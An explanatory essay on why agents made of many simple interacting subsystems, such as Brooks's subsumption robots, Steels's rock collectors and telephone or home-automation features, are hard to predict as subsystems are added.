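# Why agents built from many simple interacting subsystems are hard to predict

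## How do simple subsystems produce the behaviour of a whole agent?

In artificial intelligence and robotics, an agent is a computer system that senses its surroundings and acts on them to do a job, without a person steering it. A thermostat is a minimal example, and a robot that crosses a crowded room is a more demanding one. Many agents contain a central planner, a program that works out what to do and directs the rest of the system. Others have no central planner and consist of many simple subsystems running side by side, each linking a few sensor readings to an action. The agent's behaviour results from the interaction of these subsystems with each other and with the world. A subsystem may be only a few lines of code, but someone who has read every line may still be unable to predict what the whole agent will do, and prediction gets harder as the number of subsystems grows.

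Robot builders ran into this problem in the 1980s, when some of them gave up on central planning for practical reasons.

### Planning robots and reactive robots

Early mobile robots repeatedly sensed the world, built a model of it, planned in the model and then acted. *Intelligence Without Reason* (Brooks, 1991) gives as examples Shakey, from the Californian research institute SRI in the late 1960s, the Cart at Stanford and Hilare in Toulouse. Each robot built a two- or three-dimensional model of its surroundings, and a planner then worked entirely inside the model to produce a plan that included at least a nominal path for the robot. All three relied on large computers off the robot and on surroundings that hardly changed and that people had partly arranged for them. Even so, they were extremely slow and spent most of their computing time on perception and model building.

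The Cart, for example, moved only 3 to 5 metres an hour, because its program needed 10 to 15 minutes to take and analyse the pictures for each short lurch forward (Moravec, 1980, *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World*). It did complete several 20-metre courses, at about five hours each, according to Moravec (1981), in *Rover Visual Obstacle Avoidance*. Over such long periods, shadows shifted with the sun, and the program lost track of the robot's position.

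A planning robot is easier to predict in one way, because it makes its plan before it moves and an engineer can print the plan out. If the robot fails to carry out the plan, the engineer can compare what it did with what it planned.

A reactive agent chooses each action from current or very recent sensor readings, without planning over a model of the world. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the best-known advocate of the approach, summarized the idea as "The world is its own best model." If a robot can look again at any moment, it doesn't need a stored description of where a chair was. The term "reactive" is a little too strong for Brooks's own machines. He points out that they can hold internal state, and the historical review *Intelligence without Representation* quotes him as allowing partial models of the world. He rejected the complete central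 model and a planner that relies on it.

### The subsumption architecture

Brooks (1986), in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, set out the subsumption architecture, the design that made the approach famous. Earlier builders had divided the control program by function, with one part for perception, one for modelling, one for planning and so on, and the robot could not move until every part existed. Brooks instead divided it into layers, each adding one competence, such as avoiding objects. The engineer builds the lowest layer, debugs it thoroughly on a complete working robot and never alters it again. The engineer then adds the next layer, which can read signals inside the layer below and insert its own.

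Each layer consists of several modules. Each module is a finite state machine, which is always in one of a few named states and moves between them by fixed rules. Sixteen states were more than enough for any module Brooks had written by then. A module can also store a few values and call a small function, for example one that adds up forces. Modules send short messages along fixed, one-way wires. They have no shared memory or common timing, and they don't acknowledge the messages they receive. An input line holds only the newest message, so each new message overwrites any the module hasn't read yet. Brooks remarks that messages get lost quite often, which the design tolerates.

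Layers interfere with each other through inhibition and suppression. In inhibition, a signal on an extra wire to a module's output blocks that output for a preset time, and any messages the module sends during that time are lost. In suppression, a signal on an extra wire to a module's input blocks the usual messages for a preset time and replaces them. The engineer has to choose this time, called the time constant, for each connection. In Brooks's listing, for instance, the module Avoid suppresses the command input of the module Turn with a time constant of 20. Which subsystem controls the wheels therefore depends partly on which signals arrived and when.

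The 1986 robot had three layers, the third of them only partly finished. The lowest, level 0, keeps the robot from touching things:

- Sonar turns the readings of twelve ultrasonic range sensors into a rough map of obstacles around the robot.
- Feelforce treats every obstacle as a source of repulsion and adds the repulsions up into one force.
- Runaway sends a command to move away whenever that force becomes significant.
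- Turn rotates the robot and passes the rest of the command to Forward, which drives it ahead. Commands that reach Turn during the movement are lost.
- Collide checks for objects straight ahead and sends a halt signal to Forward if it detects one. It sends this signal whether or not the robot is moving.

Level 1 makes the robot wander. The Wander module produces a new heading about every ten seconds. The Avoid module treats that heading as an attracting force, combines it with the repulsion from Feelforce, and sends the resulting direction to Turn, where it suppresses the commands from Runaway.

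Level 2 makes the robot explore. When the robot has stood idle for a few seconds, Whenlook inhibits the wandering and starts a search for a corridor of free space. Brooks intended to do this search with stereo cameras, but used a sonar-based substitute. Pathplan then replaces Wander's random headings with headings towards the far end of the corridor. These also go to Avoid, so the robot still swerves around obstacles.

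With level 0 alone, the physical robot moved to a large empty space and stayed there until something came near. Two people could herd it through doors and between rows of disk drives by walking at it. With level 1 added, it set off in a random direction after a few seconds and tended to overshoot slightly into places where Runaway reacted. With level 2, it usually headed for the most distant point in the room, making detours around people and squeezing between obstacles to get there. It hit nothing in a few hours of running, although Brooks concedes that the moving obstacles were deliberately slow.

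The robot's response to unreachable goals shows how the modules combine. Sometimes faulty sonar readings led the robot to select a goal on the far side of a wall. It drove towards the wall until the attraction of the goal and the repulsion of the wall nearly cancelled. Avoid discards any movement that would take less than about a second, so it sent no heading and the robot stood still. After a few seconds, Whenlook detected that the robot was idle and started a search for another corridor. No module checks whether a goal is reachable, but the robot still gives up on unreachable goals because a threshold in one layer happens to work well with a timer in another.

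That is the attraction of the design. The accidental combination was useful here, but nothing in the wiring guarantees that the next one will be. Brooks himself came to doubt how many layers one could stack in this way.

### A simpler model: conditions, actions and a priority order

Time constants and lost messages make Brooks's design awkward to reason about on paper. Wooldridge's textbook chapter *Intelligent Agents* presents a version without them, which he describes as a simplification.

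Let P be the set of all possible percepts, where a percept is everything the agent's sensors report at one moment, and let A be the set of actions. A behaviour (Wooldridge's word for a subsystem) is a pair (c, a), where the condition c is a subset of P and a is an action in A. When the world is in state s, the sensors deliver a percept see(s), and the behaviour fires if see(s) belongs to c. Several behaviours may fire together, so the agent needs arbitration, a rule for choosing which of them gets control. Wooldridge uses an inhibition relation that ranks all the behaviours in a single order of priority. If b₁ ≺ b₂, then b₁ inhibits b₂. The agent performs the action of the firing behaviour that no other firing behaviour inhibits. If no behaviour fires, the agent does nothing.

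Choosing an action this way takes little computation. If n is the number of behaviours or of percepts, whichever is larger, even a naive program needs a number of steps that grows no faster than n², and hardware can decide in constant time. A single decision is also easy to predict from the percept and the list of behaviours. A sequence of decisions is harder to predict because each action changes the world, and the changed world produces the percept that selects the next action. The list specifies only which action follows from a percept, not how that action changes the world or what the agent will perceive next.

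Wooldridge and Brooks assign priority in opposite directions. In Wooldridge's model, lower layers override higher ones, so obstacle avoidance, at the bottom, takes precedence over everything above it. In Brooks's design, higher layers override lower ones, as when Avoid, in level 1, suppresses the commands of Runaway, in level 0. Teaching material can mix the two. *Reactive and Hybrid Architectures* (Payne, 2013), a set of university lecture slides, gives lower layers precedence on one slide and has higher-level behaviours inhibit lower ones on another.

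Wooldridge's robot avoids obstacles because its avoidance rule outranks the others. Brooks's robot avoids them because Avoid factors in the repulsion when it computes its heading, and because the halt signal from Collide travels on a separate wire that level 1 doesn't interfere with. If an engineer added a layer to Brooks's robot without accounting for obstacles, the robot could steer towards them, with only the halt signal left to stop it. After the same mistake, Wooldridge's robot would still avoid obstacles, provided the avoidance rule outranked the new one.

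### The rock-collecting robots

Wooldridge illustrates the model with a problem from the researcher Luc Steels. A group of robots has to collect samples of a valuable rock on a distant planet and bring them back to a mothership. The locations of the rocks are unknown, but they tend to lie in clusters. Hills and valleys prevent the robots from communicating with each other by radio, but the mothership sends out a plain signal that weakens with distance. A robot can therefore return by moving towards stronger signal, or "up the gradient".

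Five rules are enough for a robot that works alone. For robots to cooperate, one of those rules has to change and a sixth has to be added. Each robot also carries radioactive crumbs, which it can drop for other robots to detect and pick up.

| Priority | Name | Robot working alone | Robot with crumb trail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | Obstacle rule | Obstacle detected: change direction | Same |
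| | Drop rule | Carrying samples, at the base: drop them | Same |
| | Return rule | Carrying samples, away from the base: go up the gradient | Carrying samples, away from the base: drop 2 crumbs and go up the gradient |
| | Pick-up rule | Sample detected: pick it up | Same |
| | Crumb rule | (none) | Crumbs detected: pick up 1 crumb and go down the gradient |
| Lowest | Random rule | Always: move randomly | Same |

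The robot's behaviour depends on the order of the rules as much as on the rules themselves. A robot carrying a rock follows the return rule before the pick-up rule, so it passes other rocks on its way home. The random rule can always fire, but it controls the robot only when no other rule can.

The rules also depend on facts about the world that they do not include. If a robot can still detect a rock after dropping it at the base, the pick-up rule makes it lift the rock, the drop rule makes it put the rock down, and the cycle repeats forever. The five rules work only if rocks at the base stop counting as samples, which is the kind of condition a designer may meet by luck and never write down.

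A robot that finds a rock lays two crumbs at every step on the way home. An empty-handed robot that comes across this trail follows it outwards and removes one crumb at every step. If it finds a rock, it lays two more at every step on its return, so each successful round trip leaves the trail one crumb thicker. If the rocks have run out, no robot lays new crumbs, and a trail from a single trip disappears after two fruitless visits. In effect, the robots share a memory of where the rocks are and update it when the rocks are gone, though no robot stores a location.

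In *Cooperation Between Distributed Agents Through Self-Organisation*, Steels simulated the original version with 100 rock samples and between 8 and 256 robots, averaging the time needed over 50 experiments. With crumbs, the average fell from about 2,500 time steps for the smallest group to slightly under 1,000 for the largest. Without them, a small group had needed about 30,000. Most of the remaining wasted time came before any robot had found the first rock. In one experiment with 16 robots, from roughly the seventeenth rock onwards, the time to reach a new rock equalled its distance from the base, with two exceptions.

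Steels stresses that he had not programmed the path to strengthen or disappear. He was more surprised that he had not programmed the direction in which robots follow it either. His robots move towards the highest concentration of crumbs, and on average more crumbs lie near the rocks, so the robots tend to move towards the rocks as a side effect. Wooldridge's version does program the direction, with a crumb rule that makes the robot go down the gradient, away from the base.

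### Emergent behaviour

Emergent behaviour is behaviour of the whole agent that no single subsystem was written to produce. Payne distinguishes coded behaviour, which is in the program, from observed behaviour, which is what someone watching the agent would describe. The two do not match one to one. His example is a robot with two coded behaviours. One drives it forward with a slight pull to the right, and the other turns it away from obstacles. When the robot is near a wall on its right, it follows the wall, though the program contains no instruction to follow walls.

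Steels called wall following emergent because describing it requires a new category, a constant distance to the wall, which the robot neither senses nor uses. Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère disagree in *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life*. They accept that the language of the design must differ from the language in which an observer describes the running system, but they also require that the link between the two be hard enough to see that an observer who knows the design is still surprised. Wall following fails their test because anyone who knows the two behaviours can work it out. They also suggest that the flocking of simulated birds, which passed in 1987, might no longer pass because computer graphics has made it familiar.

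The disagreement is partly about words, but it matters for prediction. Under Steels's definition, emergent behaviour can be perfectly predictable, as wall following is. If the definition requires surprise, "emergent behaviour is hard to predict" becomes nearly true by definition and explains nothing. The broader definition is better because it leaves open how hard a given case is to predict, and why. Emergence in this sense differs from the "emergent abilities" of large trained models, which are skills that appear as models grow, and from the philosopher Mark Bedau's narrower notion of weak emergence, which covers only what one can derive by simulation.

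Emergence also makes an agent's actions harder to explain after the fact. Brooks notes that when many behaviours are active at once, or switching rapidly, it is often hard to say which of them produced a particular series of actions. An engineer who can't tell which part caused a movement will struggle to predict what the parts will do next.

### Four things one may want to predict

"Hard to predict" is vague until one says what the prediction is about. There are at least four possibilities, and an agent can be easy to predict in one respect and hopeless in another:

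1. The exact trajectory: where the agent will be, and what it will do, at each moment of a run.
2. Task success: whether it will do its job in a given run.
3. The frequencies of outcomes: how often it succeeds or fails over many runs, or how long it takes on average.
4. The effect of a design change: what will be different if somebody adds a subsystem, alters a rule or moves a threshold.

Someone who could predict the exact trajectory for every starting position and every variant of the design could calculate the other three, but knowing those three would not be enough to predict the trajectory. In the simulator for his 1986 robot, Brooks gave every turn and every movement a random error of up to 5 per cent. The robot still followed two corridors in turn, went around an obstacle and ended up near each goal, though not exactly on it. Someone who knew the design could have expected the robot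 to arrive, with some confidence, but could not have drawn its path. Steels's averages provide another kind of knowledge. They can be used to estimate roughly how long 256 robots need, but not to predict which robot will find the first rock.

Ronald and Sipper (2001), in *Surprise versus unsurprise*, describe an imaginary engineer who knows how often a robot succeeds but cannot explain its path or predict the effect of a change. The robot clears rubbish from office floors at night, and the engineer produced its control program through an automated process of variation and selection. In tests it removes 72 per cent of the items it finds, which satisfies the customer, but the engineer cannot explain its strange paths across the floor in terms of sensors and motors. If the customer asks for the same robot in a different building, the engineer can only run the process again. Ronald and Sipper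 contrast this robot with a mail cart that follows a line painted on the floor, whose behaviour is fully understood.

The importance of each target depends on the user and the situation. A customer who buys a cleaning robot cares about frequencies and hardly at all about paths. When the robot is near a staircase or a child, each single run matters, and knowing the average is not enough. An engineer improving the robot most needs to predict the effect of a change.

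That last target can be split further, as the rock collectors show. Suppose we move the crumb rule above the pick-up rule. A robot that follows a trail to a cluster of rocks now stands on crumbs and next to a rock at the same time. The crumb rule wins, so the robot takes a crumb and walks on, leaving the rock behind. We can see from the table, without a simulation, that the change is bad. It is much harder to say how bad, because the robots would still pick up any rock that had no crumbs around it, they would wear away the misleading trails as they walked, and every rock they did bring home would start a new trail.

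## Why does each added subsystem make the behaviour harder to predict?

Anyone who adds a subsystem to a working agent has to understand both the new part and its effects on the existing parts. In his advice on debugging, Brooks pointed out that once a robot has a second layer, a fault can come from the first layer, the second, or their interaction. He recommended testing the first layer thoroughly enough to rule it out. The builder then only has to change the second layer, whether the fault lies there or in the interaction.

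The number of possible sources of a fault grows quickly with each added layer. When a third layer goes on top of two trusted ones, a new fault may come from the third layer alone, from its interaction with either of the others, or from an interaction among all three. With a tenth layer, a new fault may come from that layer alone or from its interaction with any of the 511 possible combinations of the nine below it, for a total of 512 possible sources.

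### Counting the combinations

With n subsystems there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs that might interact. If any selection of subsystems can be active at the same moment, there are up to 2ⁿ sets of active subsystems, counting the empty set. If each subsystem is also in one of k internal states, like the finite state machines in Brooks's robot, the agent has up to kⁿ joint states. A joint state specifies the state of every subsystem at one moment. For k = 4 the numbers are:

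| Subsystems | Pairs | Sets of active subsystems | Joint states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 16 |
| 10 | 45 | 1,024 | 1,048,576 |
| 20 | 190 | about 1 million | about 1.1 × 10¹² |
| 40 | 780 | about 1.1 × 10¹² | about 1.2 × 10²⁴ |

Adding a subsystem to an agent that has forty creates forty new pairs, doubles the number of possible sets of subsystems and, if each subsystem has four states, quadruples the number of joint states. A patient engineer can check the 780 pairs among the original forty by hand. A computer that checked a million joint states per second would take about a second for an agent with ten subsystems but about 38 billion years for one with forty.

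### What the counts leave out

These figures are upper bounds and a poor measure of how hard a particular agent is to predict. Forty thermostats in separate houses, each on or off, have 2⁴⁰ joint states. Anyone can still predict them one house at a time, because no thermostat affects another.

A strict priority order also limits the number of possible responses. In Wooldridge's model only one rule acts at a time, so forty rules allow at most forty-one responses to a percept, counting doing nothing. Many combinations of firing rules also can't occur. The six rock-collecting rules would have 64 possible combinations if each could fire independently, but the random rule always fires, and the drop and return rules never fire together because a robot can't be both at the base and away from it. That leaves at most 24 combinations, and for each one the priority order selects one of six actions.

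Engineers who check such systems by computer can save a great deal of work by testing only the joint states that the system can reach. Au and Atlee (1997) did this in *Evaluation of a State-Based Model of Feature Interactions*, where they described optional telephone services as state machines and combined them. However, engineers first have to find out which states are reachable, and for a robot that depends on the world as well as on the program.

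A problem may also involve only a few subsystems at once. *Detecting Performance-Relevant Changes in Configurable Software Systems* (2025) deals with programs whose users can switch features on and off. One of its artificial test cases has ten independent features, so 1,024 possible configurations, but in some versions a slowdown requires only a very few features to be on together. If two are enough, six well-chosen configurations will expose the fault, because six can cover every pair of the ten features in all four combinations of on and off. Real programs often have fewer configurations than their number of features implies, since many features require or exclude each other.

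So far the formulas have overestimated how hard an agent is to predict, but they can also underestimate it. Wooldridge's rules store nothing, so k = 1 and kⁿ = 1 however many rules there are. The rock collectors are still hard to predict, because their behaviour depends on state outside them: the positions of the rocks, the crumbs and the other robots. The formula kⁿ limits only the number of states inside the agent. To judge how hard an agent is to predict, we need to know which subsystems affect each other, and how.

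### How one subsystem affects another

The most visible way an added subsystem changes an existing one is by overriding its signal. When Avoid suppresses the commands from Runaway, Runaway keeps computing them, but they no longer reach the wheels. *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction* (Zave, 1999) shows how a priority rule changes the conditions under which a subsystem acts, using two telephone features, B1 and B2, that both deal with calls to a busy line. B1 has the enabling condition E1, and B2 has E2. If B2 has priority, B1 acts only when E1 holds and E2 does not. Without a priority rule, an engineer who added B2 would have had to rewrite B1's condition this way.

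The same is true of Wooldridge's rules. If we number them from the highest priority down, rule i has the written condition cᵢ, but it acts only on the percepts in cᵢ \ (c₁ ∪ … ∪ cᵢ₋₁), that is, those that meet its own condition and no higher rule's. The written condition of the pick-up rule is "sample detected", but the rule acts only when the robot also detects no obstacle and is carrying nothing. A new rule at the top of the list can narrow the conditions under which all the rules below it act, even though nobody has edited them. This was harder to see in Brooks's robots. Brooks reported in *Challenges for Complete Creature Architectures* (1990) that a major criticism of his scheme was that its programming language did not mention priorities explicitly.

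Subsystems also compete for the same motors or other equipment. Sometimes both get through and produce behaviour that neither would have produced alone. Brooks's first robot, for example, stood still in front of a wall because attraction and repulsion had cancelled out. In telephone exchanges, features may compete for a bridge, the device that links a second call to a line. Three-way calling and call waiting both need one, but the exchange in Au and Atlee's example allots only one bridge to each line. Brooks also mentions displacement activities, in which an animal with two conflicting and equally appropriate things to do does something inappropriate instead.

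Subsystems can also interfere with each other through timing. Zave describes a phone feature named Call ASAP, which waits until two phones are idle, rings its own subscriber, then rings the other person and connects them. If any step fails, it tries again after a short time. This works when only one of the two people uses the feature. If Alice and Bob both use it to reach each other, the two copies start at about the same moment when both phones become idle and block each other, so both calls fail. Both copies then wait equally long and fail again, although both phones are free between attempts.

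Finally, one subsystem can change something in the world that another subsystem senses. Marghalani, Aljoby and Arslan (2026), in *SHACR*, describe an apartment with three home automation rules. One sends a robot vacuum on a daily round, another registers that somebody is present when the entrance motion sensor detects movement, and the third unlocks the front door during the day if somebody is present. When the vacuum drives through the entrance, the door unlocks with nobody at home. In another of their examples, a heater warms a room until a motorized window opens, the room cools, and the heater comes on again.

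An engineer can find overrides and shared motors by reading the wiring diagram carefully, but the diagram does not show how subsystems affect each other through their surroundings. Finding the fault in the apartment requires knowing where the vacuum cleaner drives and what the motion sensor reacts to, and neither fact is in the rules.

### A loop in the rock-collecting rules

The endless lifting and dropping of a rock that stays detectable at the base is a fault of this last type. Wooldridge does not discuss the problem, but it follows from the rules as he prints them. Take a robot working alone, with one rock and no obstacle nearby:

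| Situation | Rules that fire | Rule in control | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the base, carrying the rock | Drop, random | Drop | The rock lies at the base |
| At the base, empty-handed, rock detected | Pick-up, random | Pick-up | The robot carries the rock |

The second result recreates the first situation, so the cycle repeats. Each rule is correct on its own. An engineer would find nothing wrong when testing the drop rule with a loaded robot at the base and the pick-up rule with an empty-handed robot among the rocks.

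Changing the priorities cannot remove the loop without also stopping the robot from collecting or delivering. In both situations, the only other rule that applies is the random rule, which always fires. If it ranked above the pick-up rule, the robot would never collect anything, and if it ranked above the drop rule, the robot would never deliver anything.

With several robots, the loop would ruin the mission. Each robot would get stuck on its first delivery, and an empty-handed robot that came close enough to detect the pile would get stuck there too. If each robot carries one rock at a time, the eight robots in Steels's smallest group would have brought home at most eight of the 100 rocks.

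The obvious repair is to change the condition of the pick-up rule to "sample detected and not at the base". After a delivery only the random rule fires, and the robot wanders off to search again. But the pick-up rule now depends on delivery. To write it, an engineer must know where other rules put rocks down as well as how to recognize a rock, and must revisit it whenever those places change. Suppose somebody later adds a rule that makes a robot with a weak battery drop its load on the spot. The robot drops the rock, detects it, picks it up and drops it again. Because this loop can happen away from the base, the pick-up rule needs another exception.

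The hardware also affects whether the repair works. If a robot just outside the base can still detect and reach a rock inside it, the robot will take the rock, carry it back a short way and drop it. This loop has more steps but accomplishes just as little. Whether it occurs depends on how far the sensor and arm can reach compared with the size of the base, and none of these quantities appears in the rules.

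Other repairs replace this dependence with a different one. A closed container at the base would hide the delivered rocks, so the pick-up rule could stay the same, but the design would then rely on the container. A timer could switch off the pick-up rule for a minute after each drop. That requires no knowledge of the base, but it adds memory to the robot, and the engineer has to choose another time constant.

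Picking things up and dropping them again can be useful. Ants gather their dead into heaps this way. *From Local Actions to Global Tasks* (Beckers, Holland and Deneubourg, 1994) describes mobile robots that gathered 81 scattered objects into one pile, coordinating their movements only by sensing and changing their surroundings. An engineer therefore can't forbid every such cycle, and has to decide case by case whether it accomplishes the task.

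### One decision is easy to compute, a whole run is not

The list of rules defines a function f that takes a percept and returns an action. If the world is in state s, the agent performs the action f(see(s)), and the world moves to a new state, g(s, f(see(s))). Predicting where the robot will be after a hundred steps means going through this cycle a hundred times. Wooldridge's limit of about n² computing steps applies only to f. Nobody has written down g, which covers everything else, such as the slope of the ground, the friction of the wheels and the movements of other robots.

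Even someone who knew g roughly would have trouble predicting the agent's behaviour. Wooldridge points out that an agent only partly controls its surroundings, so the same action in apparently identical circumstances can have entirely different effects. The agent's percepts are uncertain too. Brooks describes a robot whose compass gave different directions for north in different parts of its territory. The readings were consistent at any one place, but an observer could learn them only by taking that compass, or a similar one, to the exact spot.

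The rock collectors' behaviour depends heavily on g. With the same five rules, they bring home rocks if delivered rocks disappear from view, and get stuck on the first one if delivered rocks stay visible. The designer has written only half of the cycle, which explains the difficulty better than emergence itself does. Wooldridge suggests that the word "emerges" implies that the relationship between individual behaviours, environment and overall behaviour is not understandable. That goes too far, since wall following is emergent and easy to understand.

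The cycle also explains why an added subsystem can disrupt old ones that it never overrides. A rule added at the bottom of Wooldridge's priority order changes the agent's choice only for percepts to which the agent previously did not respond. But the new rule's actions take the agent to new places, where the old rules receive percepts that nobody has tested them on. When Brooks added wandering to level 0, he did not change Runaway, but it now had to work in places the robot had not visited before. This weakens his advice on debugging, because thorough tests of the first layer cover only the situations the robot reaches with that layer alone, so a fault that appears after the second layer is added may have been in the first layer all along.

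Brooks saw a way to prove that a single behaviour works. Wall following, for example, can mean keeping the readings of three sonar sensors within certain ranges. The engineer considers every world that could have produced such readings and shows that, in each one, the robot's action leads to new readings within the same ranges. The same reasoning applies to every later step, so the robot keeps following the wall. But the proof assumes that wall following controls the wheels the whole time. If another behaviour takes over even briefly, the readings may leave those ranges, and the proof no longer applies.

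Brooks had nothing similar for several behaviours together. He listed two unsolved problems with the existing schemes for combining them. Nobody knew how well the schemes would scale, and builders had no analytic tools for predicting how the behaviours would clash or otherwise affect each other. Brooks was the best-known advocate of such robots and had been building them for five years, so his account is strong evidence that the tools did not exist in 1990. It does not show that nobody could develop them, and Brooks called both problems key research areas.

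### The feature interaction problem in telephone software

Telephone engineers had already run into the same difficulty. In the 1960s, computer-controlled exchanges made it possible to add features such as call forwarding to the ordinary phone call. Calder, Kolberg and colleagues (2002) report in *Feature Interaction* that different developers usually write these features at different times and test them in isolation or with one particular service. Au and Atlee define two features as interacting if one of them behaves differently when the other is present. Zave stresses that many interactions are useful and intended. The feature interaction problem is that developers have had no effective way to find and control the others.

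In *Making a Simple Interface Complex* (1996), Nancy Griffeth, a researcher at the American telephone research company Bellcore, describes a case from her own household. Someone calls voice mail to listen to messages, then wants to call one of the people back, and presses the hang-up switch only briefly between the two calls. The telephone exchange treats a brief press as a "flash", a signal that puts the current call on hold and opens a line for another, so voice mail stays on hold during the next conversation. When the person hangs up after that conversation, the phone rings because a call is still on hold, and whoever answers hears the voice mail menu.

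Each feature in this story works as intended. A short press should put a call on hold, and a phone should ring if its owner has forgotten a waiting caller. The trouble arises because the same switch both ends and holds calls, and the same ring announces both new callers and forgotten ones. Timing also matters here, because the length of the press determines whether the call is ended or held.

Griffeth also examined eight common features, which form 28 pairs, and found specified interactions in 20 of those pairs, 37 interactions in total. Engineers already knew about these interactions and had written rules for them, so the true number may have been higher. The formula for pairs therefore did not exaggerate much in this system. Zave's explanation is that all telephone features modify the same basic service, real-time communication between people. A robot's subsystems are similar in that they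 all steer the same body.

One of Zave's examples closely resembles the rock collectors' loop. Alice's office number forwards every call to a mobility service, which sends the call to wherever Alice is. When she is in the office, the service sends the call to the office number, which forwards it back to the service.

Other interactions involve more than two people. Calder and colleagues describe a subscriber, A, who has blocked outgoing calls to C. A calls B, who is forwarding calls to C. If the call goes through, A's blocking has failed, and if it doesn't, B's forwarding has failed. Such conflicts are very difficult to detect because the two features may run at different stages of the call and in different parts of the network.

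### Finding interactions in advance

Unlike the robot builders of 1990, telephone researchers developed tools to detect interactions. Bellcore had published a benchmark of known interactions. Au and Atlee managed to describe 15 of its 19 features as state machines, and their program detected 11 of its 23 interactions. They hoped it would eventually detect 15.

One interaction in the benchmark involves automatic callback, which a caller can activate after getting a busy signal. The exchange then monitors the busy line and sets up the call once the line is free. If the person being called has call waiting, the exchange can put a second call through during a conversation, so it sends no busy signal and the caller can't activate automatic callback. A program can find this interaction because the missing signal is part of the formal description.

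Five years later, Calder and colleagues judged that, in general, neither manual inspection nor simple testing was tractable, because the number of possible scenarios grew so fast with the number of features. Many research groups had turned to filtering, in which a low-effort method discards the unlikely combinations and a more demanding one examines the rest. There was little published evidence of how well the software engineering methods worked in practice. The general question is still open. *The Security Feature Location Problem* (2026) lists interactions between security features as a research challenge, and warns that unexpected interactions can create vulnerabilities even when developers implement each feature correctly.

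Home automation is closer to robotics, because its rules also affect each other through the physical world. Marghalani and colleagues collected 203 rules from public sources, adapted them where necessary and distributed them over 70 simulated apartments. The average apartment had only about three rules, but 39 of the 70 had at least one conflict, and 88 of the rules were involved in conflicts. The researchers built this collection for testing, so the figures do not measure how common conflicts are in real homes.

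They then asked a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, to find the conflicts. From the text of the rules alone, it identified 42 of the 88 rules and wrongly flagged 14 of the 115 harmless ones. When the researchers added a map of the apartment that included physical effects, such as a moving vacuum cleaner setting off a motion sensor, it identified 70 and wrongly flagged 20. Three worked examples in the prompt raised the number of correct identifications to 62 without the map and 79 with it. Claude Sonnet 4 dates from 2025, and newer models may be better at inferring the physical effects without a map.

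Before the researchers added the examples, the model with the map found 34 of the 38 cases in which two rules gave contradictory commands to the same device, but only 16 of the 31 in which one rule set off another through something like temperature, light or smoke. The map also had to exist beforehand. Marghalani and colleagues could fill in the physical effects from device documentation and the text of the rules because an apartment contains a limited number of known devices. The designer of a robot for unfamiliar terrain has no such documentation for the hills and rocks the robot will meet.

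## What happened when robot builders added more layers?

In his essay *Intelligence without representation*, Brooks asked how many layers an engineer could stack before their interactions became unmanageable. By 1987 his group had run three layers on a physical robot and six in simulation, and he was planning a robot with about fourteen.

### Herbert, the can collector

Jonathan Connell programmed the planned robot, Herbert, to wander through offices, take empty soda cans from people's desks and bring them home. *A Colony Architecture for an Artificial Creature* (Connell, 1989) describes more than 40 independent behaviours running on 24 processors while the robot worked in an ordinary office with people moving about. Herbert used a laser rangefinder to find cans, an arm to collect them, and a compass and proximity sensors to get home.

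Herbert's subsystems were more separate than those of the 1986 robot. According to *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990), no behaviour sent messages to any other. Each one read sensors and passed its output to an arbitration network, which drove the motors. Fifteen behaviours controlled the arm. The can finder steered the robot until the arm was in front of a can. The arm behaviours monitored the wheels and started searching when the wheels stopped. When something broke an infrared beam between the fingers, the hand closed, and the arm then retracted.

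Brooks saw this as an advantage. A person could put a can into the hand, and the arm would retract as if the robot had found the can itself. But the same sensor reading can have several causes. The rule that starts the arm when the robot stops, taken literally, would also start it when the robot had stopped for another reason, such as a person in a doorway. Removing the wires between behaviours removes the interactions an engineer could have found in the wiring diagram, but leaves interactions like this one.

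Accounts of how well Herbert worked differ in tone. Connell calls it a working robot. Brooks lists the parts of the task that Connell demonstrated: avoiding obstacles, following walls, recognizing can-like objects, and finding and picking up a can with the arm. In *On Three-Layer Architectures*, a chapter from the late 1990s, the Jet Propulsion Laboratory roboticist Gat calls Herbert very unreliable and says there is no record of it ever completing a whole retrieval flawlessly. Gat still found its capabilities impressive and wrote that no later robot with a subsumption architecture had matched them.

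These accounts are compatible, because a robot that can do every part of a job may still rarely finish it. Suppose a retrieval takes ten steps and each step works 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The whole retrieval then succeeds about 35 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁰). For it to succeed 90 per cent of the time, each step would have to work about 99 per cent of the time. This calculation assumes that behaviours don't interfere with each other, so Herbert's unreliability is weak evidence that its behaviours did. A log of which steps failed and why would be better evidence.

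### Tooth and Rocky III

Two robots with a similar but easier task did much better. Tooth, completed in the summer of 1989, was 30 centimetres long and had two small processors with about 2,000 bytes of memory each. It searched for styrofoam coffee cups, picked them up and carried them to a light bulb. A year later, Rocky III used the same control method to do a similar task outdoors. Gat reports that both robots ran many dozens of trials without failing.

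Brooks's design and the robots Tooth and Rocky III all had layers, but their builders connected the layers differently. Brooks's Avoid module replaced the commands of Runaway, so it had to deal with obstacles itself. In Tooth and Rocky III, a higher layer gave input or advice to the lower one, which still did its own work. The designer of the higher layer could then rely on what the lower layer could already do, without rebuilding it. A serious drawback of Tooth and Rocky III was that nobody could give them a different task without rewriting their program.

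The robots differed in their tasks as well as in their use of advice or suppression, so their results don't establish that advice works and suppression doesn't. Gat concedes that Herbert was much more ambitious, since it had to find its cans with a laser vision system. The record of the two smaller robots is also less conclusive than it sounds. If "many dozens" means 60 trials, a robot that fails 5 per cent of the time would still have about a one in twenty chance of completing them all without a failure. The two robots do show that a layered agent without a planner can be dependable at a small job.

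### An aircraft controller

The most specific criticism came from outside Brooks's laboratory. For *Experiments with the Subsumption Architecture* (1991), Hartley and Pipitone built a controller that flew a simulated aircraft from take-off to landing. Their main conclusion, which Gat quotes at length, was that the architecture is not modular enough. Higher layers interfere with the internal workings of lower ones, so engineers can't design the layers independently, and each new layer tends to be more complicated than the last. Even a small change to a low-level behaviour or to the vehicle meant redesigning the whole controller.

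This is a serious problem for Brooks's method, which works only if nobody needs to change a finished layer. An engineer who fits different sensors or a stronger motor has to change the bottom layer, but every layer above it depends on its original details.

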